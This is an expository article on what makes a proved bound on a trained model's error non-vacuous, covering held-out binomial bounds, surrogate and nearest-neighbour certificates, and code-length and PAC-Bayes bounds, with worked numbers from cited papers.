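# What counts as a non-vacuous guarantee about a trained model's behaviour

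## What a guarantee says, and when it says nothing

In machine learning, a guarantee is a proven mathematical limit on how badly a trained model can perform. A typical guarantee limits the share of new pictures that an image classifier will mislabel. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked on such limits since the 1970s, largely to explain why a model that fits its training data also does well on other data. Newer research tries to prove how well a particular network performs by analysing its internal computations. Part of the motive is safety, since a proof about a powerful AI system would cover cases that nobody had tested.

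A guarantee that a classifier makes mistakes at most 100% of the time is correct but worthless, because it is true of every classifier. Researchers call such a guarantee vacuous, and classical theory mostly yields vacuous guarantees for large neural networks. Two people can disagree about whether the same guarantee is vacuous because they compare it with different things.

### Models, losses and risks

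Here, a model is a function $h$ that takes an input $x$ and returns an output, such as a label for a picture or a probability for every possible next word. The model's weights, a long list of numbers, determine the function, and training adjusts them to fit a collection of examples. The examples come from a data distribution $D$, a probability distribution that describes how often each input occurs and with which correct answers. Nobody can write down $D$ for photographs or English text, so people only have samples from it.

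A loss $\ell(h(x), y)$ scores one output against the correct answer $y$, with higher scores for worse outputs. The zero-one loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Language models predict tokens (words or pieces of words), and their usual loss is the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one eighth, the loss is 3 bits.

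Averaging the loss over the whole distribution gives the model's true risk, and averaging it over a finite sample $S$ of $n$ examples gives its empirical risk:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(h(x),y)], \qquad \hat R_S(h) = \frac{\ell(h(x_1),y_1)+\dots+\ell(h(x_n),y_n)}{n}.$$

With the zero-one loss, the true risk is the long-run error rate, which is what people want to know. Anyone with the sample can compute the empirical risk, but the two can differ greatly. For example, a lookup table that stores every training picture with its label and guesses at random on all others has zero empirical risk on the training data, but with ten equally common labels its true risk is close to 90%. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) states that once the choice of $h$ depends on $S$, the empirical risk on $S$ is a biased estimate of the true risk. So a guarantee needs either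 fresh data, where a calculation with the binomial distribution is enough, or some further argument that the model has done more than memorise.

A sample can also be unrepresentative by chance, so a guarantee computed from one comes with a failure probability $\delta$, the probability of drawing a sample for which the guarantee is false. $\delta$ is not the share of inputs that the guarantee leaves out. If a hundred research groups each draw their own sample and compute a ceiling by the same method, with $\delta = 0.01$, then on average at most one of them will get a false ceiling, and that group won't be able to tell from its calculation.

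### The five slots

A guarantee is easier to understand when broken into five parts: the model it covers, the property it guarantees, the inputs it applies to, how certain it is, and what it assumes. Two guarantees with the same headline number can differ in all five.

Some guarantees cover a different model from the one that training produced. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, proved their result about a randomised network, which draws new weights from a probability distribution for each input. Other work proves results about a compressed copy. In both cases the guarantee applies to a surrogate, a simpler or more convenient model that stands in for the one of interest. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that nothing in general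 ensures that the original and its altered version behave alike, so a good guarantee for the altered version need not carry over to the original. The objection seems right, but it can be answered by proving a separate limit on how often the two models disagree, as Bazinet and colleagues do.

A guarantee covers only the property that its loss measures. An upper bound on next-token loss does not limit how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) states its theorems for any scoring function that can be formally specified. Accuracy on a sorting task is easy to specify, but for dangerous advice, writing the specification is most of the problem.

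A guarantee about average loss may not cover every input the model might receive, though that is the natural reading of an average. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) bound the average loss over the stretches of text that occurred in the training data, with the next token drawn afresh after each. They state plainly that the guarantee does not cover new stretches of text. They argue that this average is still informative, because in most places many different tokens could come next, so a model cannot do well on fresh draws by remembering the one it saw.

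The value of $\delta$ sets how certain a guarantee is. Bazinet and colleagues use $\delta = 0.01$, while Than and Phan use 0.05. A guarantee deduced from the weights alone involves no sample, so it has no $\delta$.

The usual assumptions are that the examples are independent draws from $D$ and that the loss has a maximum. Neither holds automatically for language. Tokens in the same document depend on each other, so *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) counts each whole document as a single example, which leaves far fewer examples. The log-loss has no maximum, because it grows without limit as the probability the model gives the actual next token approaches zero. The paper therefore mixes the model's predictions with a small share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens, so that every token gets a probability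 of at least $\alpha/V$. The guarantee then applies to the mixture, not to the original model. Another assumption, usually unstated, is that the inputs in use come from the same $D$ as the sample. If users start sending other kinds of input, the theorem is still true but doesn't cover those inputs.

### Three forms of guarantee

Most guarantees about trained models take one of three forms.

A statistical bound infers the true risk from a sample. In symbols,

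$$\Pr_{S\sim D^n}\!\left[\,R(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + \varepsilon(n,\delta)\,\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample $S$, the true risk is at most the empirical risk plus a margin $\varepsilon$. If the model errs on 3% of the sample and the margin is 2 percentage points, the bound on the true risk is 5%. The margin shrinks as the sample size $n$ grows and widens as $\delta$ gets smaller. When $S$ is the training data, the margin must also widen with some measure of the model's complexity, because a complex enough model could have fitted the sample by memorising it. Nearly all the theoretical effort goes into measuring that complexity.

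A deductive bound takes the weights as fixed and known, takes an input distribution that someone has written down, and proves a limit on the average. Gross and colleagues use the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(h(x),y)] \ge b,$$

where $f$ is a score, higher for better outputs, and $b$ is a number that a computer works out from the weights. The proof consists of a general argument that the calculation never overstates the score of any model of that type, together with the record of running it on this one. No sample enters, and luck plays no part. The price is that $D$ must be explicit. Gross and colleagues take short sequences of whole numbers, all equally likely. For text from the internet there is no such formula, and a deductive bound about "typical prompts" would first need a definition of typical.

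The remaining form drops averages altogether. A worst-case bound concerns every input in a region around one chosen input $x$:

$$\max_{x' :\, \|x'-x\|\le r} \ell(h(x'),y) \le b.$$

With the zero-one loss and $b = 0$, this means no change to $x$ of size up to $r$ can make the model give a wrong answer. Researchers call this property local robustness. For a photograph of a stop sign, the region might contain every version in which each pixel is slightly lighter or darker. The guarantee needs no data distribution, and it rules out even a single failure inside the region, which a bound on the average does not. A model with a true risk of 1% still makes about 10,000 mistakes in a million uses, and they could all involve the same kind of input. But a worst-case bound for one photograph doesn't cover the next, which needs its own proof.

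### Vacuous compared with what

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) defines a vacuous bound as a trivial upper limit on the true error, such as one above 100%. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a network will misread fewer than 500% of new handwritten digits. Such bounds occur because the complexity term in the margin can grow far past the largest value that the loss can take. A vacuous bound can still be valid. *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022) points out that a method that always returns the number 2 gives a valid but useless bound on an error rate. The same paper suggests ranking vacuous bounds by estimating how many training examples each would need to become non-vacuous.

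An upper bound on a model's error rate can be below 100% and still be too weak to show that the model beats random guessing. Suppose someone proves that a classifier for ten equally common kinds of object has an error rate of at most 95%. This rules out a classifier that is right less than one time in twenty. But picking one of the ten labels at random, without looking at the picture, gives an error rate of only 90%, so the model could still be worse than guessing.

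"Vacuous" is therefore incomplete until somebody names the trivial value, the value that a bound must improve on to count. Published usage varies. Dziugaite and Roy count a bound as nonvacuous once it puts the error below 1, that is, below 100%. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues measure against random guessing. Bazinet and colleagues use two words, at least for problems with two classes, where they call a bound non-trivial if it lies below 50%. Even so, the first word slips in their hands. They computed Than and Phan's bound for a network on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and got 90.58%. They describe their way of computing it as a means to non-vacuous results, call the outcome "almost trivial" next to the 90% of a random predictor, and elsewhere list the method as one that gives vacuous bounds. Each description is defensible, given a suitable trivial value. (The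 figure is no verdict on the method in general. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, Than and Phan report ceilings of roughly 30% to 56%, where guessing errs 99.9% of the time.)

The trivial value depends on the quantity being bounded as well as on the rival predictor. For accuracy the direction is reversed, because the guarantee is a lower bound, so it must lie above the trivial value to be non-vacuous.

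| Quantity | Limit known without any model | Uniform guessing | Best predictor that ignores the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, $C$ classes (a floor) | 0 | $1/C$ | share of the commonest class |
| Error, $C$ classes (a ceiling) | 1 | $1 - 1/C$ | 1 minus that share |
| Log-loss per token, $V$ tokens (a ceiling) | none | $\log V$ | entropy of the token frequencies |

With balanced classes, the last two columns agree for accuracy and error, but otherwise they can differ a great deal. Suppose that a filter has to pick out harmful requests, which make up 1% of the total. A filter that lets everything through errs on only 1% of requests, so a proved error ceiling of 4% doesn't show that a filter does better than that, even though random guessing between the two labels errs half the time. The gap is smaller in the task that Gross and colleagues study, where a network must name the largest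 of four whole numbers, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 63. A uniform guess is right about 1.6% of the time, but always answering 63 is right about 6.1% of the time, since 63 is the most likely maximum.

Log-loss needs more care because it has no natural upper limit. Uniform guessing gives each of $V$ tokens the probability $1/V$, so its loss is $\log V$. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) puts this at about 11 nats (natural-log units) for a vocabulary of 50,000, which is 15.6 bits. Mixing a share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing into the model's predictions caps the loss at about $\log(V/\alpha)$, or 22.3 bits for $\alpha = 0.01$. A proved upper bound of 20 bits would then be like the 95% above, because it is lower than the cap but worse than guessing. The loss from uniform guessing also depends on the size of the vocabulary. *Sparse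 Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) puts it at 15.6 bits for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and 18.0 bits for Google's Gemma-2B, which has a larger vocabulary, so an upper bound of 17 bits would be vacuous for GPT-2 but non-vacuous for Gemma-2B.

Uniform guessing is a weak baseline for language, because a few words make up most of any text. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found that the 2,500 most common words account for about 74% of a large web corpus. A predictor that ignores the context and assigns each token its overall frequency as a probability has a loss equal to the entropy of those frequencies, $-\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$. By a rough conversion, Chung and Kim's totals for a vocabulary of 49,000 tokens give 9.7 bits per token, about 6 bits below uniform guessing. An upper bound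 of 12 bits would therefore show that a model has learned something, but not that it has learned more than token frequencies. Markov chains, which predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones, provide a stronger baseline, and the token-level work by Lotfi and colleagues includes that comparison.

The other parameters can also make a guarantee vacuous. A worst-case bound with $r = 0$ covers only the input $x$, and running the model once on $x$ would establish the same thing. With $\delta = 1$, any ceiling is valid, including zero.

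A bound's tightness, meaning how close it lies to the quantity it limits, is separate from how far it improves on its trivial value. If the trivial value is the 90% error of guessing among ten classes, a proved ceiling of 30% on a model whose true error is 2% is non-vacuous but loose, while a ceiling of 91% on a model whose true error is 90% is tight but vacuous. People report tightness as a difference or as a ratio, and a ratio depends on whether it compares accuracies or errors. Gross and colleagues divide the proved accuracy by the true accuracy. If a model is right 98% of the time and its proved accuracy is 49%, that ratio is one half. In terms of error, the proved ceiling is 51% and the true value is 2%, so the ceiling is more than twenty-five times the true error. The difference is 49 percentage points for both accuracy and error.

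Both measures require knowing the true risk. If the input is four whole numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and a computer can run the model on every one. That is impossible for photographs or text, where the best available substitute is an estimate from data the model has never used.

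## The bound that a held-out test set gives

A held-out bound is an upper limit on a model's true risk, computed from data that played no part in training or choosing the model. The calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic and uses only the numbers of test examples and mistakes, so it works the same way for a decision tree and for a language model with a trillion weights. A more elaborate guarantee is worth using only if it offers something this one doesn't.

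### A test with no failures

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of all inputs, and someone tries it on $n$ inputs drawn independently from the data distribution. It passes each trial with probability $1-p$, so it passes all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Now choose a failure probability $\delta$ for the bound, and keep only those values of $p$ for which a clean record has a probability of at least $\delta$. Since $1-p \le e^{-p}$, they all satisfy

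$$\delta \le (1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

If the true failure rate were above this ceiling, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ trials would be below $\delta$. At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/0.05)$ is 2.996, so the ceiling is about $3/n$. With no failures, the ceiling is about 1% after 300 trials and 0.03% after 10,000.

Lowering $\delta$ from one in twenty to one in a million multiplies the ceiling by only 4.6. Guaranteeing a lower failure rate is harder, because a ceiling ten times lower takes ten times as many trials without a failure. A single failure among the $n$ trials raises the 95% ceiling from $3.0/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

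### A test with some failures

When the model makes $k$ mistakes in $n$ trials, the same reasoning applies to the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of $k$ or fewer mistakes:

$$\mathrm{Bin}(k,n,p)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

The exact upper bound is the largest $p$ for which this probability is still at least $\delta$. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) calls this bound "essentially, perfectly tight", because for any classifier whose true error is not too small, it fails with probability almost exactly $\delta$. A method that uses only $k$ and $n$ can therefore hardly improve on it.

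A computer finds the exact ceiling at once, but there is no simple formula for it, so papers often use looser versions. One comes from the Chernoff inequality, $\mathrm{Bin}(k,n,p) \le e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(k/n\,\|\,p)}$ for $p > k/n$. Here kl is the relative entropy, a measure of how far apart two error rates are:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The KL ceiling is the largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(k/n\,\|\,p)\le \ln(1/\delta)/n$. Replacing the relative entropy by the smaller quantity $2(p-q)^2$ gives the Hoeffding ceiling, which fits on a pocket calculator:

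$$p \le \frac{k}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If a model makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 trials, the exact upper bound on its error rate at 95% confidence is 1.18%, the KL bound is 1.26% and the Hoeffding bound is 2.22%. The Hoeffding bound's margin above the observed 1% is nearly seven times the exact bound's.

| Mistakes in 10,000 | Exact binomial | KL | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 1.22% |
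| 100 | 1.18% | 1.26% | 2.22% |
| 1,000 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| 5,000 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.2% |

The Hoeffding margin is the same 1.22 percentage points in every row, because it has to be wide enough for a model that errs half the time. An observed error rate fluctuates less when the true rate is low. In samples of 10,000, its standard deviation is 0.5 points at a true rate of 50% and 0.1 points at 1%. The exact and KL limits account for this, so they help most when the model's error rate is low.

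Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators certify AI systems by sampling them and applying Hoeffding's inequality. Their example is an emergency braking system for cars, held to aviation's target of at most one failure per billion hours of operation. If we treat that target as a rate per sample, a Hoeffding margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about $2.3\times10^{18}$ samples. The KL limit, which also holds for averages of scores between 0 and 1, reaches the same ceiling with about 4.6 billion samples if none of them fails. This is still an enormous test, though it needs 500 million times fewer samples than Hoeffding's inequality.

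Another common practice is to report the observed error rate plus or minus two standard deviations. Langford objects that this interval has zero width after a perfect test, which wrongly implies that a finite test can prove a model never errs. For decision trees on small public datasets, he also found intervals that extended below 0 or above 1, whereas the exact bound always stays between 0 and 1.

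### What the bound needs

Langford describes testing as a game between a learner and a verifier, in which the learner must commit to a classifier before seeing the test examples. A learner can easily break this condition without cheating, by choosing the classifier that scores best on the test. Suppose a thousand classifiers each guess at random between two labels, and all take the same test of 100 examples. Every one has a true error of 50%, but the luckiest will probably get only about 34 wrong. The exact 95% upper bound on the error rate for 34 mistakes in 100 is about 43%, which is below that classifier's true error.

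The remedy, called a union bound, is to divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With a thousand candidates, the ceiling for 34 mistakes rises to about 54%, which is a true bound. On a large test the correction raises the ceiling only slightly. For a model that makes no mistakes on a test of 10,000, it goes from 0.03% to 0.10%. But the correction is valid only if the list of candidates is fixed before the test. A developer who looks at the results, adjusts the training and tests again is choosing from many more models than the few that were built. Counting every model that training might have produced leads to the complexity penalties of training-data bounds.

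The examples must also be independent. In Langford's example of rain forecasting, one day's weather resembles the next, so independence is a fair approximation only for days that are far apart. Similarly, 10,000 frames from 100 videos may carry little more information than 100 separate pictures. The same-distribution assumption applies here too, and no calculation on the test set can confirm it.

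The held-out bound needs no other assumptions, but some sampling methods do. Levy and Perl use a tool that assumes a network's confidence scores under small disturbances of the input are normally distributed, after a transformation if necessary. When the disturbances are random typing errors in text given to language models, the scores often fail a test of normality. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee then no longer holds, though the estimates remained accurate in the cases they cite.

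### Certifying a network through a surrogate

Test examples need labels, and a label used for testing can't also serve for training. Kääriäinen and Langford (2005), in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, note the complaint that a test set "wastes examples" which learning might need. They offer a way round it for anyone who has spare inputs without labels. Train a classifier $h$ on part of the labelled data and compute a held-out bound for it from the rest. Then train the final classifier $f$ on everything, and count how often $f$ and $h$ give different answers on the unlabelled inputs. Whenever $f$ is wrong, either $h$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

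$$R(f)\;\le\;R(h)+\Pr[f(x)\neq h(x)].$$

Disagreement is a yes-or-no outcome, so the exact binomial limit applies to it just as it does to mistakes, and measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answers. The limit holds however complicated the final classifier is.

Bazinet and colleagues generalize this to any surrogate $h$ that has a good guarantee of its own. Their image experiments used two target networks, a small convolutional network for MNIST (handwritten digits) and a ResNet18 (a standard 18-layer image network) for CIFAR10. They held out 10,800 and 9,000 training images respectively and used them, without their labels, to measure disagreement between target and surrogate. The targets' test errors were 0.50% and 5.84%. The certified upper bounds on error, at 99% confidence, depended heavily on the surrogate.

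| Surrogate | Ceiling for the MNIST network | Ceiling for the CIFAR10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random part of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Network trained on a few examples picked by an algorithm (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Compressed network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Randomised network | 4.83% | 28.13% |

In every row, the upper bound applies to the original network with its weights unchanged. The best surrogate is also the simplest, a network trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the remaining examples. Its guarantee is therefore an ordinary held-out bound, and the whole certificate has the form that Kääriäinen and Langford described in 2005. The other surrogates rely on training-data bounds.

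Part of the looseness comes from double counting. When the surrogate is wrong and the target is right, the two disagree, so the sum counts that input once as a surrogate error and once as a disagreement. The disagreement rate is always at least $R(h)-R(f)$, and therefore the sum is at least

$$R(f)+2\,[R(h)-R(f)].$$

For every percentage point by which the surrogate is worse than the target, the gap between the ceiling and the target's true risk grows by at least two points. The compressed CIFAR10 surrogate had a test error of 14.95%, about nine points worse than the target's, so more data could not bring that certificate much below 24%. A useful surrogate therefore has to be nearly as good as the target. For a large model, the kind of surrogate that worked best would require training a second large model.

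Bazinet and colleagues also certified two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT2, which they had trained to sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative. Here the property was the Huber loss, a measure of the distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, which in their set-up cannot exceed 0.18. The ceilings were 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT2, against test losses of 0.012 and 0.010. By their formula, a model that always gives both labels a probability of one half has a loss of 0.08. DistilBERT's ceiling beats that trivial value, but GPT2's is non-vacuous only in comparison with the maximum of 0.18. (In terms of error rate, both ceilings are below the 50% of random guessing.)

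### A certificate from nearest neighbours

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, certify a network using its last hidden layer. A classifier network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a final linear step converts the representation into a label. Göring and colleagues replace that linear step with a nearest-neighbour rule, which they call a decoder. The rule has no weights to train. It finds the $k$ reference pictures whose representations are closest to that of the input picture and outputs their most common label.

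They split the labelled data into five parts, or folds. For each fold $j$ they train a network $f_j$ on the other four and build a decoder $h_j$ from its representations. They also train the network $f$ that they want to certify, on all the data. The inequality has one more link than before:

$$R(f)\le \Pr[h_j(x)\neq y]+\Pr[h_j(x)\neq f_j(x)]+\Pr[f_j(x)\neq f(x)].$$

The terms are the decoder's error, the disagreement between the decoder and its network, and the instability of training, which is how much the predictions change when a fifth of the data is missing. Göring and colleagues measure the first two on the held-out fold and the third on the standard test images, without their labels. They apply a KL limit to each term, add the three limits, and report the smallest sum over the five folds and seven values of $k$, using a union bound to account for the selection.

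At 95% confidence, the ceiling on a ResNet-18's error on CIFAR10 is 13.0%. The paper's abstract reports a gap of 8.0 percentage points between this ceiling and the test error, but in the tables the gap is 8.3 points for ResNet-18 (13.0% against 4.7%) and 8.0 for the larger ResNet-50. On CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, ResNet-50 has a ceiling of 44.6% and a test error of 19.4%. Random guessing would be wrong 99% of the time, so the ceiling is clearly non-vacuous, though it is more than double the test error. In all these cases, the certificate covers the trained network itself.

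Other architectures had worse bounds. The bound for a small vision transformer on CIFAR100 was 99.3%, the sum of 43.7% for the decoder, 20.2% for disagreement and 35.4% for instability. For a plain feedforward network on CIFAR10 it was 95.5%, which is worse than the 90% error of random guessing, although the network's test error was 44.6%. Göring and colleagues call this result correctly vacuous because the network "genuinely" fails. But a network that is right more than half the time among ten classes has learned a good deal, and the bound reflects none of it.

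The 23.1% figure on ImageNet is a different kind of result. It covers a nearest-neighbour decoder that uses frozen representations from DINOv2, an image model from Meta. The decoder has 40,000 labelled reference pictures, and it got 20.9% of a separate test set of 10,000 labelled pictures wrong. Because no network is trained for the task, the disagreement and instability terms vanish, leaving a held-out bound with a KL limit. The exact binomial limit, with the same allowance for seven values of $k$, would be about 21.9%. The same procedure gives a bound of 65.8% on CIFAR10 for a ResNet-18 with random weights, well below the 90% error rate of random guessing. Since that network has had no training, much of the decoder's ability must come from its labelled reference pictures.

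Göring and colleagues also report a bound of 43.0% for the DINOv2 decoder on ImageNet-V2, a later collection meant to replicate ImageNet. This is a new bound from new labels, because they rebuilt and retested the decoder on ImageNet-V2 pictures, though they describe it as an extension to distribution shift. The margin is 5.5 points instead of 2.2, mainly because the test set is smaller, but they attribute the increase to the harder setting. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 pictures, so a test set of one fifth has 2,000. With 10,000 test pictures, the margin at the same error rate would have been about 2.6 points.

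### When labelling is simpler

Both methods depend on fresh inputs from the right distribution. If those inputs are labelled, they also give an ordinary held-out bound on the target. The researchers had labels in these experiments but chose to ignore them, as Kääriäinen and Langford had also done. The last column below shows roughly the exact binomial limit that the labels would give if the network's error on those inputs matched its reported test error.

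| Network | Test error | Certified ceiling | Ceiling with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional (Bazinet and colleagues, 99%) | 0.50% | 1.79% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 (Bazinet and colleagues, 99%) | 5.84% | 17.36% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-18 (Göring and colleagues, 95%) | 4.7% | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR100, ResNet-50 (Göring and colleagues, 95%) | 19.4% | 44.6% | 20.1% |

A test set would need very few labels to improve on the 17.36% bound. Bazinet and colleagues found that the disagreement term needs between one and two thousand unlabelled inputs to be tight. If someone labelled 1,000 pictures for the CIFAR10 network and found 58 mistakes, the upper bound on its error rate, at 99% confidence, would be about 7.8%. With 100 labelled pictures and six mistakes, it would be 14%.

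The nearest-neighbour certificate is also less direct than it could be. Its held-out folds have labels, so a direct bound on the error of each fold's network could replace the first two terms. That error is never larger than the sum of the two rates used in its place, so bounding it directly would normally give a tighter ceiling. The indirect bound helps with diagnosis, because it separates poor representations from an unstable training procedure. Göring and colleagues are interested mainly in this diagnosis, and test it with an experiment that deliberately spoils the representations.

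Disagreement is more useful when labels are very hard to get, for example when each needs a panel of doctors or years of waiting for an outcome, and a closely matching model already has a certificate. It also helps once a test set has been used to develop a new model. Suppose a model made 100 mistakes on 10,000 labelled examples, so its error rate is at most 1.18% at 95% confidence. Its developers study those mistakes and produce a new version. They can't fairly test the new version on the same examples, but the old model's bound still holds. If the two versions disagree on 100 of 20,000 fresh unlabelled inputs, their disagreement rate is at most 0.59% at 95% confidence. Adding the two bounds gives an error rate for the new version of at most 1.77% at 90% confidence.

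Replacing a model with a smaller copy is a similar case. Bazinet and colleagues compared their language models with copies that stored each weight in only 4 bits, and in the best case they could bound the change in error rate at about two percentage points. Even at 4 bits per weight, the models were too large for a useful compression bound, but the comparison did not need one.

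## Bounds computed from the training data

A training-data bound uses the same examples to train the model and to compute an upper bound on its error, so its margin must allow for every model that training could have produced. A union bound over a thousand candidates widens the margin only slightly, but a network with 471,000 weights of 32 bits each has about $2^{15{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. Dividing the failure probability $\delta$ equally among them would give a margin of about 930 percentage points for 60,000 examples.

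Dividing $\delta$ unequally works much better. Models with short descriptions get large shares and so have small margins, while the far more numerous models with long descriptions get tiny shares. The resulting bounds are called Occam bounds, after Occam's razor. They are useful when training produces a model that fits the data well and has a short description.

### The code-length bound

Start with a single model $h$, chosen before anybody saw the data. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its true risk exceeds its empirical risk by more than $\varepsilon$:

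$$\Pr\left[R(h) > \hat R_S(h)+\varepsilon\right]\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Now fix a code, a rule that gives each model a string of bits from which a decoder can rebuild it. The code length $L(h)$ is the length of that string. Allow model $h$ a failure probability of $\delta\,2^{-L(h)}$, so that each extra bit halves its share. Setting the right-hand side above equal to this share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives each model its own margin:

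$$\varepsilon_h=\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

By the union bound, the probability that any model at all breaks its ceiling is at most the sum of the shares, $\delta\sum_h 2^{-L(h)}$. The total stays within $\delta$ if

$$\sum_h 2^{-L(h)}\le 1,$$

which is the Kraft inequality. It holds for every prefix-free code, meaning a code in which no string is the beginning of another. To see why, toss a fair coin over and over, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails. The record begins with the string for $h$ with probability $2^{-L(h)}$. It can't begin with the strings of two different models, because the shorter string would then be the beginning of the longer one. These events exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111, for example, have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

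So with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every model in the code satisfies

$$R(h)\le\hat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Since the bound holds for all the models at once, it holds for whichever one training picks, by whatever procedure. The code that assigns strings to models has to be fixed before the data arrive. Otherwise someone could assign the trained network the string 0, and its code length would be only one bit. The same formula applies to choosing among a thousand candidates, because ten-bit strings can label them all.

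Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that this works because few models have short descriptions. At most $2^k$ models can be described by strings of $k$ bits or fewer, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a large sample by luck.

They also prove a sharper version for models that make no mistakes on the sample. Putting each model's share $\delta\,2^{-L(h)}$ in place of $\delta$ in the ceiling for a flawless test gives

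$$R(h)\le\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

which relies on the approximation $1-p\le e^{-p}$. Solving $(1-p)^n=\delta\,2^{-L(h)}$ for $p$ directly gives a lower ceiling. For 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the three calculations come out as follows.

| Code length | Square-root penalty | Ceiling at zero training error | Same, without the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 7.6 points | 1.2% | 1.2% |
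| 24,000 bits | 37 points | 28% | 24% |
| 100,000 bits | 76 points | 116% | 69% |
| 1,200,000 bits | 263 points | 1,386% | 99.9999% |

A code of 24,000 bits is 3 kilobytes, about two pages of plain text. Its penalty is 0.37, so the bound can still be lower than the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. At 1,200,000 bits the penalty is 2.6, and the bound is vacuous even if the training error is zero. To keep the square-root penalty to one percentage point, a model would have to fit into 13 bits. The sharper formula allows only about 860 bits for the same penalty, even with zero training error.

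The values in the last column never reach 100%, however long the code is. Calling a bound non-vacuous whenever it is below 100% therefore rules out no bound from a formula of this type. Even a ceiling of 99.9999% would qualify, though it is plainly vacuous compared with random guessing.

Yang and colleagues also point out that two rules can fit the training data and have comparable guarantees, yet give different outputs on inputs outside the training distribution. If a shortcut that works only on the training distribution has a shorter code than the intended rule, the shortcut gets the better guarantee.

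### PAC-Bayes

Weights are real numbers, and writing one down exactly can take infinitely many bits. Rounding solves the problem, but it raises the question of how much precision each weight needs. PAC-Bayes bounds answer it by replacing the single model with a probability distribution over models. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to $\delta$ and "approximately" to the margin.)

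Before the data arrive, somebody chooses a prior $P$, a distribution over all possible settings of the weights. After training, they choose a posterior $Q$, usually concentrated on settings that do well on the sample. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but $Q$ doesn't have to follow from $P$ by Bayes's rule, and a prior that guesses badly makes the bound loose, not false. The complexity charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL term, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

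$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right].$$

Write $R(Q)$ and $\hat R_S(Q)$ for the true and empirical risks averaged over models drawn from $Q$. In the version that Dziugaite and Roy use, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\hat R_S(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\right)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1},$$

where the small kl is the relative entropy from the held-out KL ceiling. The code-length bound is nearly a special case. Let the prior give each model the probability $2^{-L(h)}$, and let the posterior put all its weight on one model. The KL term is then $L(h)\ln 2$, and only the minor terms differ.

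The KL divergence of the posterior from the prior grows with the precision that the weights need. If the prior and posterior for one weight are normal distributions with the same centre, and the posterior's standard deviation is a hundredth of the prior's, the weight adds 5.9 bits to the divergence. At a tenth it adds 2.6 bits, and a weight that can keep its prior distribution adds none. Moving the posterior's centre by one prior standard deviation adds another 0.7 bits. The divergence is therefore small for networks that still work when noise is added to their weights, because their posteriors can be wide.

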